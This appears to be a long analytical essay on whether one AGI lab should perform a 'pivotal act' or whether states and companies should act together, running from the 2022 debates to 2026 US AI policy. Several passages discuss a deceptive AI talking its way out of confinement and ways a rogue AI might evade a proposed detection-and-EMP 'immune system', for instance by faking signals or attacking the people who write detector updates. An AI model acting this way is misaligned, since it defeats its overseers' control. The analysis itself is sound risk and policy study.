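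Pessimism about alignment lowers *p* as well as *s*, because the act needs an aligned AGI. Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build one, so on his view both numbers were tiny and the decision depended on which was smaller. Nobody can estimate that with any precision. For a fair comparison, *s* should also assume the best other use of the same people and money, and Critch believed there was a good one.

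### The step from danger to force

Critch had heard the argument for force from dozens of people. As he set it out, it has three steps:

1. Badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build a fatal one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons against the other projects' hardware, such as microscopic machines that attack GPUs, or drones with small devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) to burn out electronics.

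He accepted the first two steps, except that he wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows" in the second. Once the world is responsible for stopping the other projects, it no longer follows that one group has to do it alone.

Critch instead proposed that companies demonstrate what their systems could do before AGI, to win the support of neutral and influential outsiders for regulation. He did not want to leave the job entirely to governments, since he expected technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure. In June he developed the idea in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he accepted that involving more institutions takes more coordination but hoped that this approach would require less extreme risks.

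The April post originally referred to "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and a reader objected that the word conflates different complaints. Someone who called a new COVID test "not legitimate" in 2020 might have meant that it did not work, that it had side effects or that regulators had not approved it. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post. He changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors", so his case against acting alone rests more on consent than on official approval.

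Many readers were unconvinced by the alternative. The commenter who had called persuading institutions the biggest crux wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one group was harmful, but denied that its advocates had committed a fallacy, saying they were just much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act on it. Another reader thought most advocates would admit that a pivotal act was unlikely to work, but say that regulation was even less likely to.

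Critch is right that the third step does not follow from the first two, but it becomes much more plausible with the added premise that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. He seems to have heard this premise from people who were serious about the idea. When he pressed them, they told him that laboratories should use force "because otherwise it won't get done". He rejected their premise rather than finding a mistake in their logic, so the dispute is about whether outsiders respond to evidence. Critch wrote that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI but did not describe any in detail, and one reader asked to hear three.

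Another reply treated the choice as a matter of degree, arguing that every workable plan needs both technical and political skill, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. A group could do without political skill if it could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement, or without technical skill if it already ruled the world, but neither is realistic. Critch welcomed this reply, having considered writing about the trade-off himself as a choice between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

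One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the second step, which Critch and his opponents both accepted. The reader suggested that a safe AGI might protect people while other projects continued, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses or helping rivals reach agreements. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm large numbers of people, which breaks fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance. The leading project might then use its profits and research to stay ahead peacefully. The reader admitted that this has a major weakness, because safety takes time and money and a less careful competitor might overtake the safe project. The reader also accepted that attack is often easier than defence. If attack is much easier than defence with AGI, the second step holds, but neither Critch nor most of the people replying to him argued that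 it is.

### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch supported what he called Idea A, for "alright", in which humanity develops ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear EMP devices that can be deployed quickly over a wide area. Humanity might use them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He thought this much better than relying on explosives or mass brainwashing. He rejected Idea B, for "bad", in which the companies developing AGI plan to build these weapons themselves.

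Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to go and do it, or even just to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch succeeded. His reply expresses the same pessimism about institutions as before and gives no reason to prefer Idea B on its merits.

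Apart from fear and racing, Critch rejected Idea B mainly because an AGI would be carrying out the attack, or at least recommending it. Invading other people's property is dangerous even when humans plan it, and an AGI might be deceiving its owners or have goals they don't understand. A commenter noted that a deceptive AI trying to talk its way out of confinement might well say it had to be released to stop the bad AI companies. A team that had planned for years to use an AGI this way would be unusually ready to believe it.

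Another commenter, discussing Critch's June post, thought that a company's earlier intentions would hardly matter, because once it had an AGI, the AGI could tell its owners what would and wouldn't work. An aligned AGI might talk its owners out of a foolish attack, but its advice would come too late to prevent the fear and racing that the plan had caused while the company was still building the AGI.

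The reply also depends on a different kind of AI from the one in MIRI's plan. A defender of pivotal acts argued in a comment on the April post that an AGI able to discuss the world's strategic situation in plain English would be far too capable to be safe, unless its makers had already solved alignment for more limited systems. A minimal AGI that only designs machines cannot advise anyone on politics, and a team would be unwise to trust an AGI that can until the team has solved most of the alignment problem.

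The same defender compared the first team to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire without first holding a vote in the burning building. The comparison supports Critch's case at least as much. A fire brigade can break down doors because the public authorised it to before there was a fire, and because it answers to somebody afterwards. It also doesn't own a building on the street. Such a service is close to Idea A, while Idea B is closer to a company secretly preparing to demolish its competitors' premises in case they catch fire.

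The two ideas are harder to separate in practice. One commenter thought a company could reasonably seek help from governments first and keep Idea B in reserve, but warned that this plan could easily turn into Idea B, because the company would still decide when governments had taken too long. A company with an AGI might also be too good at persuading governments, through methods ranging from ordinary lobbying to an AI that runs the world behind the scenes. Critch's alternative avoids the problems of Idea B only if the officials who see the evidence remain free to refuse. A demonstration frightening enough to make governments listen could also start an arms race.

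## Reaching the same result through many companies and states

In his April 2022 post, Critch did not explain how anyone other than an AGI company would get the means to shut down runaway AI. He gave an example two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, and several commenters criticized the example.

### The AI immune system

Critch called his example an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, would become much harder to hack. A network of the non-nuclear EMP emitters he had suggested in April would also be ready to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

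If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, one company might design the emitters, others might manufacture them, and each government might install them on its own territory. The equipment would be the same, but more people would have to agree to the system, and more of them could stop or change it along the way.

Critch wrote that the immune system needed many more details and improvements, and he did not claim that it would be enough to make the world safe. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work, so that he could discuss how a safer world might come about.

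### Why many hands might be safer

Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that there is no pivotal weak act. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded from this that it is unsafe to expect any single actor to bring about the whole change, and that nobody should encourage one to try.

Critch thought a process would be safer because it could change the world piece by piece. For example, if one country's emitters kept destroying hospital computers by mistake, its neighbours would find out before they installed their own. A company that used an AGI to remake the world in a week would get no such warning. He also expected a shared effort to create a less dangerous relationship between AI companies and armed forces than one company's plan to act alone.

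Critch also thought a process involving many institutions would be easier, though he admitted that working this way is usually harder. His reasons were the troubles with outsiders and staff that he had predicted for a company acting alone. He added that the company's chief executive would have to worry about developers who think like "villains", a description he took from John Wentworth. Someone willing to break property laws and violate national borders for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their own employer.

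A group of states and companies would avoid these problems but face others, such as persuading reluctant members to join. Critch acknowledged that a process would have to solve "a ton of coordination problems", and he did not predict that humanity would solve them. He claimed only that a process was safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act by one institution. His claim about safety is better supported than his claim about practicality. He never compared how hard it would be to coordinate many states with how hard it would be to act alone, so his readers had little reason to believe that a process would be easier.

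### Countries that refuse

Yudkowsky answered Critch's June post by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters. He asked how it would monitor every computer on Earth, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He also asked who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

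He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He wrote that vague proposals sound less frightening, and referred Critch to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which makes the same complaint about political writing. Until Critch was more specific, nobody could tell whether Critch's idea was any less frightening.

Critch's example doesn't require a dictatorship. Each government could control the emitters on its own soil, much as it controls its own police. But then the system would not stop an AI in a country without emitters. The question of what to do about countries that refuse would remain, and nobody in the thread answered it.

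The difficulty depends on how many countries have to take part. Suppose each one has a 99% chance of joining and keeping its emitters working, independently of the rest. If a rogue AI could run anywhere, all 190 or so countries would have to do this, and the chance that they all do is 0.99^190, or about 15%. If only ten countries have enough computers to run a dangerous AI, the chance is about 90%. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the immune system is a unanimous strategy among the countries with suitable hardware, and their number grows as computers get cheaper.

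One commenter tried to restate the disagreement in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider respectable enough to discuss in public. In April, Critch had argued that strategies outside this range were not worth their downsides. In June he argued that humanity could reach a pivotal outcome without them, and Yudkowsky replied that the immune system was not an example of this. The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody could currently name a strategy that stayed entirely within the range. On a more extreme reading, every strategy that would work in practice includes something shocking.

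### What would set it off

Yudkowsky had also asked what "way more secure" meant. He wondered whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it even through hardware flaws. His example was Rowhammer, an attack that changes the contents of a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells.

This drew a long reply from a commenter with the pen name anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems. To use Rowhammer, an attacker has to know exactly which hardware and software the target uses, get it to run the attacker's code, and keep that code running undisturbed for minutes to days. In eight years, dozens of researchers had reproduced the attack, but nobody was known to have used it outside research. Engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack remotely, and they don't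 need a superhuman AI to design them. Such a machine runs fixed code from memory that software cannot alter, accepts very few kinds of input, and may consist of three computers that vote on every result.

That answers Yudkowsky on satellites and power stations. It is less help with the part of the immune system that has to recognise a rogue AI, as another commenter pointed out, because that part has to read whatever the AI sends over the internet. In response, anonymousaisafety sketched how it might work:

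1. A group of computers in a guarded building shares the job of inspecting internet traffic.
2. A computer that finds something suspicious fills in a form with a few fixed fields. A separate, very simple device encrypts the form and sends it to a central supervisor, which has no connection to the outside world. An attacker who takes over the computer can put false information in the fields but can't send the supervisor anything else.
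3. Each computer also signals a hundred times a second that it is still running, so the supervisor notices at once if an attacker crashes it.
4. People review every alert, along with the traffic that caused it, before anything fires.

This was the most detailed design in the discussion, but its author doubted that it was worth building. An attacker might still fake an alert or suppress one. More importantly, even without an attacker, the system could mistake an innocent program for a rogue AI or the reverse. Neither commenter thought that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour that a machine could look for.

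Since rogue AIs would be rare, even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks a million sites once a day and wrongly flags one in a million. It would then flag about one innocent site every day. With an error rate of one in a billion, this would happen about once every three years, which people might accept in order to survive. Human reviewers would catch some of the mistakes, but reviewing each alarm would also give a real rogue AI more time.

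As far as anonymousaisafety knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still depended on explosives, so the emitters would in effect be missiles. This makes false alarms serious, because a system in the United States that mistakenly detected a rogue AI in China or Russia would have to fire a missile at that country.

The other commenter thought any detector would have one of four problems. An imprecise detector would shut down every computer if it were quick to fire, and would miss rogue AIs if it were slow to fire. If a precise detector were never updated, its makers would have to have solved a very hard problem without testing their solution on the newest AI. If they updated it constantly, an AI could attack the people who write the updates. An AI might also pass for an ordinary research project while it shielded its computers from the pulses or learned to fake the signal that an emitter had fired.

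These objections seriously weaken the case for the immune system, but they do much less to weaken the case for a process, since Critch had offered the system only as a placeholder. They would apply equally to a single team trying to build it. The team would have an AGI to help design the detector, which is why Yudkowsky thought the job needed an AGI. But states and companies could also have AI help, and they could choose an outcome that does not depend on recognising rogue behaviour, such as control over who gets the most powerful chips.

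### Delay, and two meanings of "safer"

In his replies to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger agreed that humanity should use a process if that proved most likely to succeed, but he objected to searching only for processes. He guessed that something "more local, discrete, and act-like" would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs, and he thought the problem was already too hard to rule out options. He also worried that plans with many actors would turn into Rube Goldberg machines, which do a simple job through a long chain of steps. The extra steps would hide flaws in the part of the plan that was supposed to save the world, and committees would slow down projects that might otherwise have worked.

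Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that this was a caricature of gradual plans. Bensinger answered that he had only meant that complexity is a drawback to keep in mind, because a more complicated plan tends to have more points of failure.

Adding steps lowers the chance of success when every step has to work. Ten steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed only about 35% of the time. But adding safeguards that back each other up makes a failure less likely. If ten safeguards each stop half of all dangerous projects, and they fail independently, only about one project in a thousand gets past them all. In the immune system, the detector, the reviewers and the emitter all have to work for a shutdown to happen, but better security might stop an AI that the emitters miss.

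Bensinger then pointed out that "safer" can mean either that a project is less likely to cause a disaster itself or that a disaster is less likely overall. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the risk that a test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, red tape makes an AGI project less likely to destroy the world, if only because it may slow the project so much that it no longer matters. Bensinger was mildly sceptical that giving up pivotal acts would make a project less dangerous, and much more sceptical that it would make humanity safer overall.

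He said he was a big fan of sane, non-adversarial ideas for slowing down the whole field, but he opposed delay once a particular group was building and aligning its AGI. From then on, he expected some AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless an act or a process prevented it, and he expected careful projects to already be much slower than careless ones. Any unnecessary step would leave the careful project with less time, and it might fail to finish or cut corners on safety.

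This objection is strong against a rule that only careful companies would follow, but weaker against Critch's process, which includes states and could therefore slow the careless projects too. For example, a law that limited everyone's access to chips would not put the careful project further behind.

### Whether to talk about it

Bensinger also complained that Critch was making pivotal acts taboo, along with the people who thought humanity needed one. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that a pivotal act would be necessary should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity is ready in either case. He suspected that many people who believed in pivotal acts were already afraid to say so. He thought a pivotal act was much more likely to end in disaster if a project rushed into it at the last minute than if people had spent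 decades thinking it through in the open.

He blamed some of the danger on a wider lack of candor in public discussion of AGI. He thought people were rarely candid because they tried to sound normal and to manage each other's attitudes, which made it harder for them to learn from each other. He proposed that people blurt out what they believe and accept the consequences.

Others objected to the consequences of advocating a pivotal act. One commenter argued that people who want to make AGI safe have to influence how companies and governments develop it, which requires their trust. If much of the AI safety community advocates a pivotal act, the commenter said, decision-makers will be less willing to work with that community. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* had made a related point, that people with little influence over AI companies could do harm by urging them to act alone, without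 giving anybody something useful to do.

Critch objected to planning or advocating a pivotal act, but he discussed the subject publicly in his own posts and did not object to studying whether humanity would need one. A researcher can study that question without working for a company that plans to act on the answer, but outsiders may not notice the difference, especially if the researcher has friends at the company.

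### Sudden change

Kulveit thought the disagreement had two deeper sources. People differed on how likely disaster was if nobody did anything special, and someone who expects disaster anyway has little to lose from a wild gamble. They also differed on whether the world would change through many small shifts or a few sharp ones.

Kulveit complained that the idea of a pivotal act made people overlook small shifts. As he understood the definition, it ruled out a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. Suppose the programme works and a hundred developers are careless at the start. If a fifth of those who are still careless change their minds each year, about eleven careless developers are left after ten years. Kulveit would consider this a large improvement that other measures could add to, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions it would be no use,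 because one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Kulveit explained his view of sudden change at greater length in *Continuity assumptions* (2022). He compared a graph that jumps from a low value to a high one with a graph that climbs very steeply through every value in between. The two look alike from a distance. People who picture AI progress as a jump sort things into pairs, such as weak systems that can't help with alignment and strong ones that kill everybody, or weak acts and pivotal acts. People who picture a steep climb expect some systems in the middle, such as AIs that try to deceive their makers but are bad at it. Those systems would give researchers something to study and help convince people who doubted the danger.

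He gave the example of a company that trains a large model and keeps testing it on tasks designed to reveal deception. If progress is continuous, the model can't go from hopeless at deception to lethal in a single step of training, so the company can see the scores rising and stop. By Kulveit's count, 13 of the 43 items in *AGI Ruin* depend heavily on discontinuous progress.

A process needs time as well as warning, and a continuous climb may not provide much. A reader of *Continuity assumptions* pointed towards a better question with the idea of Lipschitz continuity, which puts a limit on how fast something can change. Let *W* be the level of ability at which AI first alarms governments, *C* the level at which it could cause a catastrophe, and *v* the fastest rate at which ability can rise. Governments then have at least

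(*C* − *W*) / *v*

years in which to act. If *v* is so high that this comes to ten weeks, a legislature is no better off than if there had been a jump. The answer also depends on *W*, which is partly up to governments, because they can decide to be alarmed sooner.

Kulveit did not think gradual progress made the world safe. He could imagine companies aligning each AI almost perfectly and people still ending up powerless, with no idea what was going on. He also pointed out that if AI improves gradually, life will get strange before it gets extremely strange, so politics may look very different by the time AGI arrives. People who expect a sudden jump usually assume that politics will be much the same as now. So if Kulveit is right, the record of past governments is a poorer guide to how they will handle AGI, whether that record gives one hope or despair.

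Bensinger said his case for a pivotal act came from his beliefs about AGI, not from a general taste for sudden or dramatic change. He argued that AGI is an invention, and every invention goes from not working to working at some point. He also argued that general skills are easier to build than skills with gaps in them. It is easier, for example, to teach someone to find their way around physical spaces in general than around every kind except parking garages. For the same reason, he expected an AI that was excellent at physics to have the makings of a good chemist. If AGI is sudden and dangerous, he reasoned, people will have to act fast. He compared the pivotal act to the one key that fits a particular lock, and did not see it as a desperate gamble.

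Kulveit was not persuaded. People with views like MIRI's expected sudden jumps in AI design, in what individual AIs can do and in how the world might be saved, and he thought these beliefs fit together too neatly to have separate causes. He suspected that a shared intuition made people favour some arguments over others, though he accepted that the arguments might still be correct. The pattern is weak evidence for his suspicion, because the beliefs would also fit together if Bensinger had validly inferred the later ones from the earlier ones.

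In the June thread, Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%, "one or two bits" below Bensinger's illustrative 10%. Each bit halves the odds, so 10% becomes about 5% and then a little under 3%. Bensinger gave the same 2–5% range for the chance that, if anything saves the future, it would be a pivotal process. He offered a deal in which each side would encourage people to take the other's option seriously while saying openly how unlikely they thought it was.

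Both figures were rough guesses, and neither man explained how he had arrived at his. They show that each thought the other's main hope was unlikely to succeed.

### How much politics a plan needs

The two sides are easier to compare if plans can mix acts and processes. The commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* who described technical and political ability as partial substitutes concluded that, on the technical side, developers should use the weakest AI that can do the job, just as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs. No advance in alignment will make an AI with unlimited power safe, but each one may make a somewhat stronger AI safe to run.

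The commenter thought that a sudden shock can change what political leaders care about, even though it does not make them wiser, and that people can prepare for such a shock. For example, a group that had met everyone at the FDA, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. The commenter had also noticed that many software engineers immediately saw danger when they heard about PaLM and DALL-E, two AI systems of the time, although they had no plan for dealing with it.

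The same trade-off applies to the immune system. With a cheap and reliable detector, a few governments could protect themselves without much help from the rest. If all major governments agreed to track powerful chips, they might not need the detector.

The most political option is a world government with powerful monitoring, which Arbital lists as a borderline case. Such a government would have the means to end the acute risk period, but it would still have to recognise AGI as dangerous, use its powers in time, and avoid building an unaligned AGI of its own, which is a good reason to call the case borderline. It would also raise Yudkowsky's questions about dictatorship again. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* doubted whether people should want a world with a single centre of power, and thought most would oppose it, particularly if they saw it as rule by American technologists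 and their "electronic pet". Another commenter proposed that the first human mind to run on a computer should become an "AI tzar" and control all other AI development through surveillance, which would also be a pivotal act, performed by a person instead of a company.

A process would also have to finish before the first company is able to act alone, and nobody knows when that will be. The commenter who thought a company's earlier intentions would hardly matter once it had an AGI to advise it received the sensible reply that a process might succeed before then. It could do so by ensuring that nobody builds an AGI that acts on its own, or by allowing one only after somebody has solved alignment. The commenter accepted this but thought a Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem had a much better chance.

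The most useful criticism came from a commenter who objected to comparing acts and processes in the abstract. The commenter argued that acts and processes may be able to reach different outcomes, and that the advantages of a process don't matter if no process can reach a safe one. It is clear why the world would be safe after the usual pivotal act, because nobody else would have the hardware to build an AGI. The commenter was not certain that the change had to come from one surprise act, but knew of no equally concrete alternative.

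Nobody in the thread supplied a full account of how companies and states could together reach the same result. The machine designed by anonymousaisafety is concrete, but the design leaves out who would pay for it and which countries would let it fire. The advice about preparing for a shock covers how a group might get governments to act, but not what they should do. The best candidate is the commenter's own example of a safe outcome, in which the few governments with authority over the most advanced chip factories agree to restrict the supply. They would also have to deal with the chips that people already own and maintain the restriction as ordinary computers improved.

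## Whether governments act on warnings

The governments that control the most advanced chip factories would restrict the chip supply only if they became convinced of the danger in time. Many people who hoped for this were counting on a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but not to end the world. In 2022 Soares argued that a warning shot would change little, citing COVID-19 as evidence.

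### The argument from COVID-19

In early 2021 Soares urged people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He saw the pandemic as a practice run for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he reported that people in the movement had been able to do "approximately nothing".

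Soares's test was gain-of-function research on viruses, an example Yudkowsky also used against Critch. By Soares's account, the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the world was nowhere near a ban. He said the government was still funding such research and spending no serious money on measures that might help.

A ban also looked easy compared with restraining AI. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and Soares thought the research's strongest backers were half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. AI companies have enormous profits at stake, and a predicted AI catastrophe is much more abstract than a pandemic everyone has just lived through. Soares concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave better after an AI warning shot has to explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in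 2021.

He considered two replies. The first was that governments may not need to do much, perhaps only avoid breaking up a company that is about to solve alignment. He admitted he did not really understand this view. The second was that officials listen to senior advisers, whereas the people who worried about pandemics were young and had worked on the problem for only a few years. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that sensible advisers of any age have much effect.

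The inference from viruses to AI assumes that a government that fails at an easy task will fail at every harder one. One commenter answered that governments are so large and odd that they can do a hard thing well and an easier thing badly, so there was still perhaps a 10% chance that they would act sensibly on AGI. Another gave examples of strong responses to threats, some of which had not yet done any harm. These included fixing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids, the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. The second commenter thought a government's response depends on whether the threat affects decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives, whether it makes a good political story and whether a remedy is ready.

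A defender of Soares replied that AGI is harder than anything on that list. The defender argued that people should not rely on governments until they see clear signs that outside advice can make at least one government perform better than any government ever has. The defender quoted Yudkowsky, who said nuclear weapons were easier because not every country could mine uranium, centrifuges were hard to build, and a bigger bomb did not make its owner richer. Yudkowsky said he would have been more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if extra power brought no extra wealth, if better software could not replace hardware, and if the button that destroyed the world "was clearly labeled".

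The defender's standard is demanding, but it makes sense for anyone who expects no second chance. The evidence that advocates had failed was weaker. When readers asked what people had tried, they got few answers. One described $30 billion for pandemic preparedness that President Biden's administration put into a large spending bill but that was later dropped. Its supporters had enough access to get the money proposed but too little power to keep it in the bill, and they had built little public support. Someone who was in Britain during the pandemic had the opposite experience from Soares and came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

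Another reader, who worked on institutions, pointed out that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major law. An eight-year, $100 million campaign contributed a good deal to the law that lets Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, negotiate drug prices. By that measure, Soares was judging the campaign against gain-of-function research too early, after less than two years.

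One commenter asked Soares whether he would think differently if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. It took until May 2025, when President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only US federal funding, far short of the global ban Soares had wanted. Still, it shows that a disaster can change policy long after people have given up on the effort. A response that took five years would be of little use with AGI if Yudkowsky is right about how fast other developers would catch up.

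### Who is ready for the shock

Soares's critics only needed to claim that a shock can change officials' priorities when somebody has prepared for it, as one of Critch's commenters had argued.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that people's response to a warning depends on how much they have thought about the problem beforehand. Its author describes seeing ChatGPT talk and knowing immediately that AI would surpass people within the author's lifetime. The author had already spent years working out what such an event would mean, how long regulation takes and who else was working on the problem. Someone without that preparation could look at the same chatbot and see a clever product. The author thinks several earlier warning shots failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening.

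A reader commenting on the same essay quoted the writer Gwern on Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved alarmingly in 2023. Gwern called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can take it as a warning while another dismisses it as a minor bug that programmers will easily fix. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms to events instead of research results.

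*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning works best if it comes early enough to be useful, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and surprises people. An incident that everyone expected changes few minds, even if it is bad. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that it would be enough to catch an AI subverting security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain, but it does not say that anyone is likely to catch one.

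According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, hardly anybody was planning for such an event. Early writers on AI safety saw no need to because they expected AI to go from apparently harmless to fatal too quickly to give a warning. The essay argues that such a sudden change now looks less likely and that ambiguous incidents need the most preparation. An alarming event might also convince a government mainly that AI is powerful and that the government needs more of it.

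### MIRI turns to governments

The year after Soares dismissed warning shots, his closest colleague, Yudkowsky, appealed to governments. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike. Nine months earlier he had asked Critch what violence would be used on countries that refused to join, and the air strike was his answer for his own proposal.

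MIRI as an institution adopted the idea in January 2024, in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Its main aim was now to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious users. MIRI would also explain its views to a broad public and continue its research as a lower priority.

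Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The second was that the public and policymakers had responded more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. Many people with no background in AI had reacted reasonably to Yudkowsky's article. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon had also attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

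Bourgon wrote that, until recently, the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation". One such solution would have been for a project to use its aligned AGI to stop all other AGI projects. He thought the new plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but less unlikely than any other plan MIRI knew of.

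If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. It also saw value in laying groundwork that officials could build on after a major AI disaster short of extinction. This is close to the argument from preparation that Soares had doubted in 2022.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that the institute was better at research than at public campaigning. She thought influencing AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Those three years are nearly over, and the United States has no federal law of the kind MIRI wanted.

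MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a halt rather than a permanent ban. It would last "a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should spend the halt making themselves cleverer, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the cleverer people. One reader asked why they did not work on making people cleverer first, and another replied that this seemed many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off.

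In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments must stop everyone from trying. In a Carnegie Endowment interview about the book, Soares said the leading companies had set out to build AI that exceeds every human at every mental task, and that chatbots were never their goal.

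That November, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Its members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI. Much of the draft deals with verification, because the parties would not trust each other. The team thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but accepted that the political will did not exist. The draft is a concrete account of how states might act together, which Critch's readers had asked for in 2022.

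MIRI had changed its mind about who should stop the dangerous projects and about whether officials would listen. It still believed that one careless developer could kill everyone and that somebody would have to coerce those who refused to stop. It also still had some doubts about officials' competence. Bourgon noted that regulators might find it hard to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, and suggested that human enhancement would be easier for them to judge. Enforcing a halt requires much less expertise from officials than running an AGI project, since an inspector can count chips without being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Someone with Yudkowsky's low opinion of governments can therefore consistently support a halt while dreading a government AGI project.

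### What would count as evidence

If Soares was right in 2022, an alarming event would lead to hearings, speeches and voluntary promises, and then governments would go back to competing with each other. Any law they passed would be too narrow to cover the most dangerous projects. If Critch was right that outsiders respond to evidence, governments would impose binding duties that AI companies would rather avoid. Over time, the states with the most powerful AI would also start negotiating limits they can verify.

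Both sides expect many speeches, so speeches alone are not evidence for either. A useful test is whether a developer who ignores a measure faces a penalty.

### American policy before the break-in

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from the leading AI developers to test their systems (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Later that year Biden signed an executive order that, according to CGTN (2026), required companies to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

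That order is some evidence for Critch's view. Officials imposed a duty on AI companies before any serious accident, largely because experts had warned them. But the duty depended on one president, and the next president revoked the order.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This was the closest thing to a trial of Critch's proposal that companies should show outsiders what their systems can do. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), more powerful models such as this one alarmed some federal officials, and the White House, which had been trying to minimise regulation, changed course and backed some safety measures.

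Officials drafted an executive order that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump called off the signing in May. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes him explaining that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

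The order Trump signed on 2 June invites companies to submit their most advanced models for review 30 days before release. It states that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an influential Trump adviser who had by then left the White House, secured both the shorter period and the voluntary approach while others pushed for a requirement.

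Critch was therefore right that a demonstration can move officials. They changed course in less than two months, even though their administration disliked regulation. But the fear of losing to China, which Miller had predicted in 2012, outweighed the warning as soon as the measure threatened to slow companies down.

### The break-in of July 2026

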